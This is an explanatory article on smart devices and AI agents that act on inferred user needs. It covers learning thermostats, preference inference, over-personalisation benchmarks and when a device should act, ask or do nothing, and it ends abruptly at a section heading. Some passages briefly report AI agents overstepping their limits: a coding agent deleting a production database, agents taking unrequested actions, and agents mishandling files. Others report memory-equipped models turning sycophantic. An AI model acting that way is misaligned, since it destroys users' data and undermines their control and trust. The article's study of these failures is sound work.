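# Connected devices that act on inferred personal needs, and how they fail their users

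## What does it mean for a device to act on inferred needs?

Some connected devices act on a need that their user has never stated. A familiar example is a learning thermostat that starts heating a bedroom in an empty house at 5:40 on a winter afternoon, because the owner has come home at about six on most recent weekdays and the room takes twenty minutes to warm up. The owner did not ask for heat that day, but the thermostat's software inferred that she would want it.

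An inferred need is something a device concludes that a person needs, based on data about them rather than a statement from them. A proactive action is one the device starts without a request at that moment. Beds that change their temperature during the night, watches that warn of an irregular heartbeat, and insulin pumps that adjust their dose from a glucose sensor all act proactively on inferred needs, as does some shopping software. The provider is the company that supplies such a device or updates its software, and an update can change how the device behaves long after the sale.

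### The loop

All these devices sense, infer, decide, act and then learn from the response. Michael Mozer's *The Neural Network House* (1998) describes these five steps unusually clearly. Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, had equipped a real house near Boulder with a system that controlled its lights, heating, ventilation and hot water.

Sensing turns the physical world into readings. Mozer's system recorded the temperature, brightness, sound and motion in every room, the state of each light, fan, door and window, and the thermostat setting. For the whole house, it also recorded the weather, energy use, energy prices, time and date. Software then summarized the readings as averages, extremes and variances over time, because a single reading carries little information about a trend.

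Inference turns those readings into estimates about people. One part of Mozer's system estimated which rooms were occupied. A motion detector misses someone who sits still, so the software counted a room as occupied until motion appeared in a neighbouring room that had been empty. Other parts, mostly neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples), forecast occupancy over the next few hours, hot water use, and the chance that somebody would enter a room within seconds. Heating needs such forecasts because a room warms slowly, so the warmth comes late if the thermostat starts heating only when the owner turns the dial.

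The decision step takes the forecasts and puts out a setpoint, the target value that the device tries to hold, such as 20°C from six o'clock. To choose one setpoint over another, the software needs a measure of better and worse. Mozer's system minimised an expected average cost:

$$J(t_0) = E\left[\lim_{K\to\infty}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{t_0+K}\big(d(x_t)+e(u_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $d(x_t)$ is the cost of discomfort when the house is in state $x$ at time $t$, and $e(u_t)$ is the cost of the energy that decision $u$ uses. Both have to be in the same currency, and Mozer chose dollars. Energy already has a price, but discomfort needed what Mozer called a "misery-to-dollars" conversion factor. This factor could be based on the productivity people lose when the house ignores their wishes, or adjusted over several months according to what the occupants would pay for gas and electricity. With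 either method, a low factor results in a colder bedroom.

A device acts by turning the setpoint into commands to equipment. In Mozer's house, one program chose the setpoints and another chose among the furnace, the space heaters and the other devices to reach them. He separated the two so that only the program choosing setpoints would have to relearn if the occupants or their tastes changed.

In the last step, the device revises its model based on the person's response. The most important response is the override, a user's manual change to something the device has set or done. Mozer treated every override as a sign of an unmet need. His lighting controller began by leaving a room dark. If the occupant switched the light on, the controller chose the lowest brightness on the next visit, then raised it each time the occupant turned it up. It learned a suitable setting within three or four visits.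 Afterwards it occasionally tried a dimmer setting, and eventually adopted it if nobody objected.

This method treats an override as a sign of dissatisfaction and the lack of one as a sign of approval, and both inferences can be wrong. A thermostat records the new temperature but not why the resident chose it. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, reviewed 541 studies of home heating and found several possible reasons. The forecast may have been wrong, or the resident may want to be in charge, be settling a disagreement at home, be looking after someone frail, or be unable to afford the scheduled heating.

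A closed-loop device measures a state, acts to change it and measures again, with little or no human input. An insulin pump that sets its dose from a glucose sensor's readings comes close to this.

### Rules, learned models and agents

Devices differ in where the link between a situation and an action comes from. In the oldest arrangement, the user writes it as a rule with a trigger and an action, such as turning on the light if someone is in the living room. Samsung's SmartThings, Google Home and Apple's HomeKit all let users write such rules. The device infers nothing about the person and runs the rule as written even when circumstances have changed. Google's *Temperature schedules for the Nest thermostat* criticizes older programmable thermostats for this, because they follow their fixed schedule when nobody is home. But the user can read the rule and find the mistake in it.

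Writing automation rules takes work. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, cite a figure of 21 connected devices in the average American household in 2025 and note that rules become harder to write as the desired automation grows more complex.

A learned model instead infers the link from the user's behaviour. Several Nest thermostats have a feature called Auto-Schedule, which builds a schedule from the temperature changes people make, without the user having to write one, according to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*. Because the model has only the recorded pattern to go on, someone who starts a new job on Monday comes home that day to a schedule based on their old routine. Yu and colleagues observe that systems that learn routines from sensor and device logs often miss what the user intended.

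An agent is software that takes several steps towards a goal on a user's behalf. Many agents now use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can interpret ordinary sentences. Yu and colleagues built an agent for the home called IoTGPT. Their example request is "make the bedroom ready for sleep", which names no device or temperature. IoTGPT first breaks the request into subtasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner, setting the humidifier and dimming the lamp. It then translates each subtask into device commands with blank values, which it fills in from the user's past preferences. If it has learned from the air conditioner that "cool" means 22°C to this user, it can apply that to a fan. Where it has no evidence, it uses a cautious default and flags the choice. The user reviews the whole plan once, before IoTGPT sends the commands.

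IoTGPT is responding to an explicit request here, so its action is not proactive, but it infers most of what to do. Language models can also make errors that a fixed rule cannot, such as planning to close smart blinds in a house that has none, so IoTGPT gives the model a list of the connected devices before it plans. In the developers' own tests, IoTGPT completed up to 85% more tasks than earlier agents, one of which had taken as long as 151 seconds on a simple instruction.

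Products mix these methods. When a user says "I'm home," a home system from the appliance brand COLMO sets the living room to 26°C, starts the humidifier and air purifier, and adjusts the curtains and lights to their usual evening settings, according to the Chinese news site ECNS.

### From an imagined alarm clock to the assistants of 2026

The idea predates the products. Mark Weiser of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in 1988 for a future in which computers disappear into everyday objects. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), he imagined a woman named Sal whose alarm clock detects her rolling restlessly before she is fully awake and asks, "Coffee?" She mumbles yes, and the coffee is ready when she gets up. The clock recognises only "yes" and "no". Weiser also warned that hundreds of networked sensors in every room could make totalitarian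 surveillance far more thorough than ever before.

Mozer, whose concern was more practical, argued that home automation had failed to catch on because somebody had to program it, and people already struggled with thermostats that allowed different temperatures at different hours. He proposed a house that "essentially programs itself". The prototype was a 1905 schoolhouse with nearly five miles of added sensor wiring. In simulations, its heating control had a lower combined cost of energy and discomfort than three alternative policies.

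On 25 October 2011, Nest Labs, a start-up founded by former Apple engineers, announced a $249 learning thermostat for the mass market. Helft (2011) reported in *"Father of the iPod" shows off his new project* that it relied on manual adjustments for a week, then set the temperature itself and refined its settings with each further adjustment. Nest's head of marketing told the news agency AFP that after a few days "you don't have to touch it again" (*Apple alums give home thermostats a new twist*, 2011). These descriptions are somewhat at odds, because the thermostat gets no corrections to learn from if nobody touches it.

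Google now sells the product. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the current model still learns from adjustments and also uses signals from the owner's phone to change when the night-time temperature takes effect or to add energy-saving periods.

Assistants in 2026 apply the loop to messages and appointments. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) discusses Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Instinct, a start-up's product. Such services monitor a user's inbox, calendar and to-do list, work out what to remind them of, and sometimes propose an action. Siegler, an investor and blogger who writes as an enthusiast, considers the user's permission essential but reports that many early adopters already let their agents complete some tasks in the background.

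### Autonomy levels, confirmation and overrides

A device that infers that its user wants coffee can ask before brewing it or brew it unasked. These responses differ in autonomy level, which is how much the device does between one point where the user is involved and the next.

Engineers have graded automation in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels now used for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for software agents, based on the role left to the user.

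| Level | Role of the user | What happens | What it would mean for home heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work; the agent helps on request or makes suggestions | The owner sets every temperature and may accept a tip |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and act together | The owner plans the weekdays, the software the weekend, and the owner can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences | The software drafts the schedule and asks how warm the bedroom should be |
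| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only in specified risky cases | The software runs the heating and asks before exceeding a budget |
| 5 | Observer | The agent acts alone; the user monitors | The owner can look at a log |

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer chooses the level of autonomy separately from how capable the software is. The Nest thermostat supports this. Its owner can set Smart Schedule to "Automatic", which lets the software change the schedule by itself, or to "Suggestions", which makes each change wait for approval, and the learning feature is the same in both. The scale does not fit household devices perfectly, though, because the owner of a thermostat on "Automatic" counts as an observer but can still turn the ring to change the temperature.

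A confirmation is the user's approval of a proposed action before it takes effect, while an override lets the user change the action afterwards. If the user is asleep, busy or unaware, a device that needs confirmation changes nothing, but one that only allows an override goes ahead with its choice. This hardly matters for a lamp, but it does for a payment. ECNS reports that when Alibaba's Qwen assistant finds a shop and picks out a milk tea in response to a spoken request, the user still has to confirm the payment.

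A study of real failures supports the emphasis on autonomy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 types of failure, all of which occurred at both low and high autonomy. Autonomy changed the form of the failure, including whether the person could notice, stop or undo it. A journalist whose chatbot declared its love for him could close the window, but a company founder learned that his coding agent had deleted his production database only after the deletion was complete. Because incident collections depend on press coverage, the study cannot show how often such failures happen, and perhaps few of its cases resemble a thermostat's failures. But the two cases differ in the way a suggestion differs from a finished action, and that distinction applies to any device.

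### What users gain

The clearest benefit is less routine work. In *Re-Thinking Smartness*, a thesis otherwise critical of smart devices, Seymour (2020) acknowledges that they automate chores and give everyone in a home hands-free access to information. Yu and colleagues found that their own prototype, IoTGPT, reduced mental effort compared with existing approaches, but their user study had only 15 participants. Siegler's estimate that the new assistants save perhaps five minutes on a task is one early user's impression.

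A device that can tell when a house is empty can save energy by not heating it, but the amount saved is uncertain. On the day of the launch, Nest's co-founder Tony Fadell told Helft that buyers would recover the price in about a year, but this was a seller's forecast. A lower bill also doesn't always mean that a household is better off. Korus-Du and colleagues point out that efficient heating and a harmfully cold home can both produce the same low meter reading.

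The gain may be largest for people who cannot operate the controls, because they cannot reach a dial, read a small display or remember a sequence of menus. Rivera-Illingworth, Callaghan and Hagras (2007), in *Detection of Normal and Novel Behaviours in Ubiquitous Domestic Environments*, name the care of elderly people as a main reason for building homes that adapt to their occupants. They present this as the promise of the field, but their own work was on recognising behaviour from sensor data. A device that asks for confirmation at every step may be no help to someone who cannot operate it, and an imperfect guess about the heating may be far better than leaving the room cold.

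These devices can also harm their users in three ways. A device can misread a need, for example by heating the bedroom at 5:40 p.m. when its owner has gone out to dinner. It can change what its user wants. After a winter at 22°C, she may find 19°C cold, though she was content with it the year before, and her overrides will then reinforce the warmer setting. It can also leave her with less control than she thinks she has. If an owner turns off schedule learning on a Nest thermostat, the thermostat keeps the schedule it has already learned. According to Google, it can still change the temperature based on whether anyone is home, until the owner finds and turns off a separate setting.

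## Why can a device predict behaviour well and still misjudge a need?

A device can misjudge a need even when its predictions are right. A thermostat might correctly predict that its owner will turn up the heating at nine every night. She may be cold, but she may also be expecting a visitor, or believe that a higher setting warms the room faster. Software that learns from behaviour can get better at predicting it without getting better at identifying the need behind it.

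### What people do, choose, want and benefit from

Designers often treat a person's behaviour, her choices, what she wants on reflection and what is good for her as the same thing. Behaviour is whatever the sensors and logs record, including her doing nothing. A choice is narrower, because she has to pick one option over others she knew about. What she wants on reflection is what she would still want after thinking it over, perhaps with the heating bill in front of her, and that may still differ from what is good for her.

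Suppose a man's bedroom stays at 16 °C throughout January and he never touches the thermostat. This behaviour reflects a choice only if he knows he could change the schedule. On reflection, he may want a warmer room but care more about having money left for food. The cold may also harm him, whatever he wants. Korus-Du and colleagues note that chronic heart, metabolic and neurological conditions can weaken the body's control over its temperature.

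The thermostat has data only on the dial setting and the temperature. Better data would not completely solve the problem, because if a resident turned the heat down and the device warmed the room anyway, it might protect his health but use money he had set aside for food. Somebody has to decide whether the device should prioritise his health or his food budget.

A high energy reading can be as ambiguous as a low one. If a household insulates its home and then uses more heat than engineers expected, it may be wasting energy, or it may now be able to afford to keep warm after years of being too cold.

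### Why more behavioural data does not settle the question

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from what they choose. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might infer that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

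Their model of online media splits the user into an impulsive side, which reacts to the item in front of it, and a considered side, which thinks ahead. The expected number of items viewed in a session, $E[T]$, and the expected net benefit to the considered side, $E[S]$, are:

$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average value of an item, and $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, $q$ is the chance that the considered side still wants more, and $p$ is the chance that the impulsive side carries on regardless. The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wants, and the second covers the items she views after she has had enough. If $E[S]$ is negative, she stays away.

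As an invented example, let $W=1$ and $\bar v=3$. With $q=0.8$ and $p=0$, the user views five items on average and gains 10. With $q=0.5$ and $p=0.75$, she also views five items on average but gains only 1. A provider that records session length sees no difference between the two cases.

If the provider then makes the less valuable service more tempting, raising $p$ to 0.8, the average session grows to six items and her gain falls to zero. Any further increase in $p$ makes her quit, so the provider would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

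Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the provider wants only to help, so the error comes entirely from treating behaviour as preference. They don't claim that every impulsive choice is bad, since tempting content can also be more enjoyable. Their model doesn't show how often the problem occurs, and it fits some devices better than others. A thermostat offers its user no obvious temptation, but a shopping assistant may record an impulse purchase and a carefully considered one in the same way.

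The model sides with the user's considered self, and nothing in her behaviour requires that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer always needs some assumption of this kind. They divide the explanation of behaviour into a goal, $R$, and a planner, $P$, which stands for the way a person turns goals into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy, $\pi$, which is what she does in each situation:

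$$P(R)=\pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows a person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, and so can predict everything she will do. Even then, for any goal, there is a planner (a procedure that turns goals into behaviour) that would produce the same behaviour. This is because a planner can output $\pi$ whatever the goal.

An owner who turns the thermostat to 23 °C every evening may want warmth and be acting sensibly. She may have no goal at all and be acting from habit. Or she may want a cold house and consistently do the opposite of what would cool it. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing her for another year would not show which is correct.

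Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify her goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. A realistic explanation has to include her particular biases, so it is longer than "she does this whatever her goal". An explanation with the opposite goal is about as short as the realistic one, because it only reverses both the goal and the planner. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

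People rule out the idea that the owner wants to freeze because they already know a good deal about what other people want and the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge "normative assumptions" and say that designers must build it in, since observation alone cannot supply it. Their result therefore doesn't make inferring needs hopeless. It matters most where sensible people would disagree, such as over whether a midnight purchase was a treat or a lapse.

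Software can mistake a repeated error for a preference if it is built on the common assumption that people usually choose the better option and err only at random. Korus-Du and colleagues report that residents form their own theories of how heating works. A resident who wrongly thinks that 25 °C will heat her cold living room faster than 21 °C may choose 25 °C every time she comes home, and the software will then infer that she likes 25 °C.

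### One override, several needs

The same ambiguity affects the override, which Korus-Du and colleagues call "one observable event but not one explanation". Suppose a resident lowers the heating from 21 °C to 18 °C at seven in the evening, and the thermostat learns to do the same every day. Whether that is the right response depends on why the resident lowered it.

| Why she lowered it | What would help | What the learned setting does |
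|---|---|---|
| She was too warm | A cooler evening setpoint | Helps, unless she was warm only because she had been cooking |
| The thermostat wrongly expected her to be in | A better forecast of when she is out | Leaves her cold on evenings at home |
| She and her partner disagree about the temperature | An agreement between them | Lets her win every evening |
| She was worried about the bill | Cheaper heat, or help with the cost | Keeps the room colder than she would like |

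Korus-Du and colleagues say that researchers can tell the explanations apart only if they know the conditions in the room, how the building responded, what the household can afford and what the residents say.

A research system called Squid shows how this ambiguity affects a device's calculations. McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024) built it from published methods because manufacturers keep theirs secret, and they describe it in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*. Squid is for households whose energy price changes every half hour. When a resident changes the target temperature, the software pairs the new temperature with the current price and updates a straight line that relates the two. Her setting lasts for a limited time, such as 30 or 60 minutes, and then the software uses the updated line to set the temperature.

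Squid models a resident's preferred temperature as a line with only two numbers, the temperature she would prefer if energy were free and how much that falls for each unit of price. It starts with 22 °C and 0.245 °C, so at a price of 20 units it sets 17.1 °C. If she has flu and asks for 23 °C at that price, this one override raises the first number to about 22.3 °C and cuts the second to about 0.10 °C under Squid's published update formula. The next time energy costs 20 units, Squid sets 20.4 °C.

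The resident had a fever, but Squid has no variable for illness. The formula can only fit her request by estimating that she likes slightly more warmth and cares less than half as much about the cost.

### How a device's own actions can confirm its mistakes

The resident can correct a mistake like this when she recovers, but if she doesn't, the device may collect data that make the mistake look right. The following example uses invented numbers.

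A thermostat moves its setpoint 20% of the way towards each override. If the current setpoint is $s$ and the user asks for $o$, the next setpoint is:

$$s_{\text{new}}=s+0.2\,(o-s)$$

The user normally wants 20 °C. She falls ill and asks for 23 °C once a day for five days. The setpoint rises to 20.6 °C after the first request, then to 21.1, 21.5, 21.8 and 22.0 °C.

When she recovers, she prefers 20 °C again, but two extra degrees may not bother her enough to get up and change the setting. The thermostat counts the lack of a change as approval and keeps the setpoint at 22 °C. After a month, its log contains thirty evenings at 22 °C with no manual correction.

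Those thirty evenings are self-confirming data, meaning that the device's own actions produced the data that seem to show its inference was right. They are weaker evidence that she likes 22 °C than they seem, because there are no recent evenings at 20 °C to compare them with. More data of the same kind would raise the software's confidence without testing its inference.

If she were less tolerant, the error would be smaller but would remain. Suppose she tolerates one extra degree and asks for 20 °C whenever the setpoint is above 21 °C. Four overrides would bring the setpoint down to 20.8 °C, where she would stop overriding it and the thermostat would stop learning. This thermostat settles at a temperature she tolerates, which may not be the one she wants. It therefore works worst for patient people and anyone who can't reach the controls.

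The example shows how an error can persist, but not how often this happens, because a real thermostat may use other signals or give less weight to old overrides. Occasional events also don't necessarily cancel out over a year, since they may all push the temperature in the same direction. An opinion piece published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes a fictional couple who keep their house cool for environmental reasons. They turn up the heating for a relative recovering from an operation, a baby grandchild, a Valentine's Day dinner and a Chinese New Year party. Every exception is warmer than their routine, so a thermostat that learned only from temperatures would end up keeping the house warmer than they want. The author argues that the thermostat would have to consult their calendar to predict what they need tomorrow.

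Experimenting might help. Mozer's lighting controller occasionally tried a dimmer setting, and a thermostat could try 21 °C for an evening to have something to compare with 22 °C. But if it again treated silence as approval, it would find the lowest temperature the user tolerates. Asking her whether she still wants 22 °C would give it evidence that its own setting had not produced, although getting used to the warmth could have changed her answer.

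### When personal data make the fit worse

Over-personalisation means fitting a device so closely to past or irrelevant personal data that it serves the person worse. One example is a thermostat that stays at 22 °C because its user wanted that temperature when she had flu. Other forms include applying a true fact where it is irrelevant, narrowing the options to what someone already likes, and combining several residents into one profile.

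Much of the recent evidence comes from chat assistants with long-term memory, which store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help her sleep. The memory system retrieves the preference because both concern sound, and the assistant may recommend fast, energetic tracks.

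RPEval pairs everyday requests with stored preferences to test whether people and language models can tell if each preference should decide the answer, contribute to it or play no part. When a preference was irrelevant, people correctly ignored it 86% of the time. The four language models tested did so between 6% and 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12%, although they were instructed to judge whether each preference applied. When writing full answers, the models rarely made the opposite mistake of ignoring a relevant preference.

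The paper concludes that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but its results don't fully fit that pattern because the smallest of the four models had the lowest score.

A typical error in these answers was what the researchers call a "filter bubble", in which the assistant offered only options that matched a stored preference when general suggestions would have been just as suitable. Someone who once said she liked Italian food might then get only Italian restaurants. She could be happy with every suggestion and never find out what the assistant had left out.

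*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with and without memory on 1,700 test items, checking for irrelevant personal references, repetitive answers and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or balance). Scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory. Part of that drop comes from the comparison itself, because a model without memories cannot bring up an irrelevant one. But the researchers also found a plausible cause. The memory systems retrieved stored facts even when a question had nothing to do with them, and the models then gave those facts more than twice as much attention as the question, after allowing for length.

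More elaborate memory systems tended to do worse. With the model GPT-4o-mini, a simple system that searched past conversations lowered the score by 32.7%, while MEMOS, a more sophisticated one, lowered it by 49.6%. Yet MEMOS was much better at recall, correctly answering about 78% of questions about earlier conversations, compared with 49% for the simple system. Filtering or compressing the memories afterwards only partly helped, and often made the useful personalisation worse.

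*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% when memories from one part of a user's life had no bearing on a question about another, and 97% when stored beliefs could lead the model to agree with the user instead of answering objectively. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these are not everyday error rates. The models that were best at avoiding these errors were not always the best at using relevant memories, so the two skills seem to be partly separate.

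All three tests used conversations, and none included the newest models. A user can also ignore an odd recommendation, whereas a device that acts on the same mistake may start playing music before the user can reject it.

Feng and colleagues also tried a remedy. Their method, RP-Reasoner, considers how a user would have worded her request if she had wanted a preference applied:

$$P(\text{intent}\mid\text{memory, request})\propto P(\text{request}\mid\text{intent, memory})\times P(\text{intent}\mid\text{memory})$$

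The last term is how likely each intention is, given what the assistant has stored. The middle term is how likely she would be to use these words if she had that intention. Someone who wanted pounding drums would probably not ask for sleep audio, so the middle term becomes small and the assistant effectively ignores the preference. The method improved intent prediction by about 35% and resolved nearly 80% of the bad answers that the researchers had collected from a commercial assistant. Several of the researchers work for Huawei, so independent tests would make the result more convincing. The method also needs a request to interpret, which a thermostat acting unprompted doesn't have.

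### Are generic devices any better?

A device that knows nothing about its user still has to pick a temperature or a product, and it will usually pick what suits most people, so using less personal data can also lead it to misjudge needs. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that the "average user" may match no real person. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful ones, a model trained on the majority view will serve the 40% badly. She cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation. She also accepts that personalisation can create filter bubbles, and that what one person wants varies with urgency, expertise and mood.

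Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared a generic agent with a personalised one. For each of 1,000 people, they paired Facebook pages the person already followed and had GPT-4o choose one page from each pair. The generic agent received no information about the person, while the personalised agent received their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The baseline was a random pick from each pair, so a consistent lean towards popular pages would come from the agent.

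Both agents made less distinctive choices than the baseline, but the difference was larger for the generic agent ($d=0.21$) than for the personalised one ($d=0.08$). Here $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. On this measure, the personalised agent preserved more of people's individuality than the generic one did.

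The personalised agent narrowed each person's choice of topics more than the generic agent did ($d=0.31$ compared with $0.21$), although it kept people more different from one another.

A second experiment used 348 people's choices of films, books and podcasts, and found a similar trade-off. This time the personalised agent picked less popular items than the people did. Its choices covered as many topics as theirs but were more alike in psychological character. The generic agent chose much more popular items but a wider variety of them. Matz and colleagues measured how popular and varied the choices were, not whether they met anyone's needs.

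The narrowing grew stronger when an agent picked items one at a time, and when it worked from a person's earlier choices of the same kind of item. Many household devices do both. A thermostat chooses one setpoint after another based on earlier setpoints, and a shopping assistant may reorder groceries based on past grocery orders. Findings about podcasts may not carry over to heating, but they give designers a reason to test devices that work this way first.

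In a shared home, a personalised device can also end up serving an average user again. If one resident wants 22 °C, another wants 18 °C, and they take turns overriding the thermostat from the earlier example, its setpoint will hover around 20 °C, which neither of them asked for. Korus-Du and colleagues warn that smart heating may treat the account holder as the whole household. If only the resident who prefers 22 °C has the app and knows how to use it, the setpoint will drift towards 22 °C, and the thermostat will have no record that anyone is too warm.

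## When should a device act, ask or do nothing?

A device that has inferred a need, possibly wrongly, can act on it, ask the user or do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes to the user, weighted by their probability.

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied this in a program called LookOut. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the chance that she wanted to schedule something, using a model trained on about 1,000 messages. If the chance was high, it opened her calendar and filled in a draft appointment. If the chance was moderate, it asked her first, and if it was low, it did nothing.

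### The act-ask-nothing rule

Take a shopping assistant that predicts that a household is running out of coffee. Let $p$ be the chance that the household wants a reorder today, $b$ the benefit of a wanted order, $c$ the cost of an unwanted one, and $q$ the cost of interrupting somebody with a question. If doing nothing is worth 0, the other two options are worth:

$$\text{act}=pb-(1-p)c\qquad\qquad\text{ask}=pb-q$$

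If the device asks first, the user can refuse an order she doesn't want, but every question interrupts her. This simplifies Horvitz's scheme, which also allows the loss from doing nothing to vary. A user in a hurry, for example, may lose more when help doesn't come.

Suppose $b=2$, $c=10$ and $q=0.5$. An unwanted order does five times as much harm as a wanted one does good, since somebody has to return the coffee or pay for it. Asking beats doing nothing when $2p$ is more than 0.5, which happens when $p$ is above 0.25. Acting beats asking when the expected loss from a mistaken order, $10(1-p)$, is less than the 0.5 lost by asking, which happens when $p$ is above 0.95. The assistant should therefore do nothing below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.95, and order without asking above 0.95. At $p=0.9$, asking is worth 1.3 and acting 0.8, so the assistant should ask even though nine orders in ten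 would be welcome.

### What moves the thresholds

The rule depends on $p$ being accurate. Suppose the assistant estimates a 97% chance that a household wants an order, but households want only 80% of the orders it rates that highly. It will order without asking because it calculates an expected value of 1.64 per order. The true average is −0.4, which is worse than never ordering, whereas asking would have averaged 1.1. If households keep the unwanted coffee, the assistant may not detect the error.

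$c$ is higher when an action can't be undone. If the shop refuses returns and an unwanted order costs 50, the assistant should order without asking only when the probability that the household wants the order is above 0.99. If the household can cancel with one tap and a mistake costs 1, the threshold falls to 0.5, provided somebody notices the order in time to cancel it. The law may also require confirmation even when the probability is above the threshold.

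A higher penalty for asking can lead the assistant to act without asking. If the user is asleep and waking her carries a penalty of 2, asking is never the best option. The assistant must then choose between acting and doing nothing, and acting is better when $p$ is above 0.83. With the same $p=0.9$, it would therefore ask during the day but order without asking at night.

A designer can avoid this by delaying the question. Horvitz measured how long people read an email before they turned to their calendars, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. It also did less when unsure. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. A shopping assistant could similarly put the coffee in the basket without buying it, so that the user can easily correct a wrong guess.

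### Careless approval

So far the user has spotted every wrong proposal. If she catches only a share $d$ of them, asking is worth less:

$$\text{ask}=pb-q-(1-p)(1-d)c$$

The last term is the cost of the unwanted orders she approves. At $p=0.9$ and $d=0.5$, asking is worth $1.8-0.5-0.5=0.8$, the same as acting, because the interruptions cancel out the benefit of the mistakes she catches.

| Share of wrong proposals the user catches | Do nothing below | Ask between | Act above |
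|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.67 and 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.79 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30% or less | 0.83 | never | 0.83 |

Careless approval matters most when the assistant's guess is weak. At $p=0.7$, asking an attentive user is worth 0.9, but asking one who catches only half of the mistakes is worth −0.6, so the assistant should do nothing. Asking for confirmation is a safe way to try out a doubtful inference only if the user reads the request.

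Evidence on how carefully people read permission requests comes mainly from software agents, and the results vary widely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the lowest rejection rate, for a coding agent that normally asks before it runs a command. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

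With $d$ at 0.136, asking would never be the best option in the coffee example. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a person spending her own money. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product change, which replaced most requests with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Such a check can recognise a dangerous command from its text, but the text of a coffee order doesn't show whether the household wants coffee.

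Whether users approve an agent's request seems to depend on what it asks. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved 97% of requests to run a single command but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. People may find plans easier to judge than commands, or plans may be wrong more often.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found more careful checking in a study of everyday tasks. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, a second left the review to a model, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

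The standing rules gave the weakest protection. The people who set them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the people who judged each action separately, and 14.5 points fewer than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions were put off until the agent was about to act, and then they usually said yes. Users approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

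With four rules each, the group must have had 35 members, who faced 245 unrequested actions, so about 60% of those actions went ahead and 40% were blocked. Given the 20-point gap, people who judged every action must have blocked about 60%, far more than the coding testers did. Some participants may have approved an unrequested action because they were happy with it, not out of carelessness.

People may also stop reading requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval ends well.

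Fewer and better-timed questions might keep $d$ higher. How closely the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) monitored an agent depended on the risk, their trust in the agent, and how tired or short of time they were. They also cared whether they could undo an action. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants wanted checkpoints during a long task, because a single confirmation at the end left them to search the whole history for an error. They accepted fewer checkpoints when the agent was accurate, and one participant would rather have done the task without the agent than check every step.

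### Why an uncertain device gains by deferring

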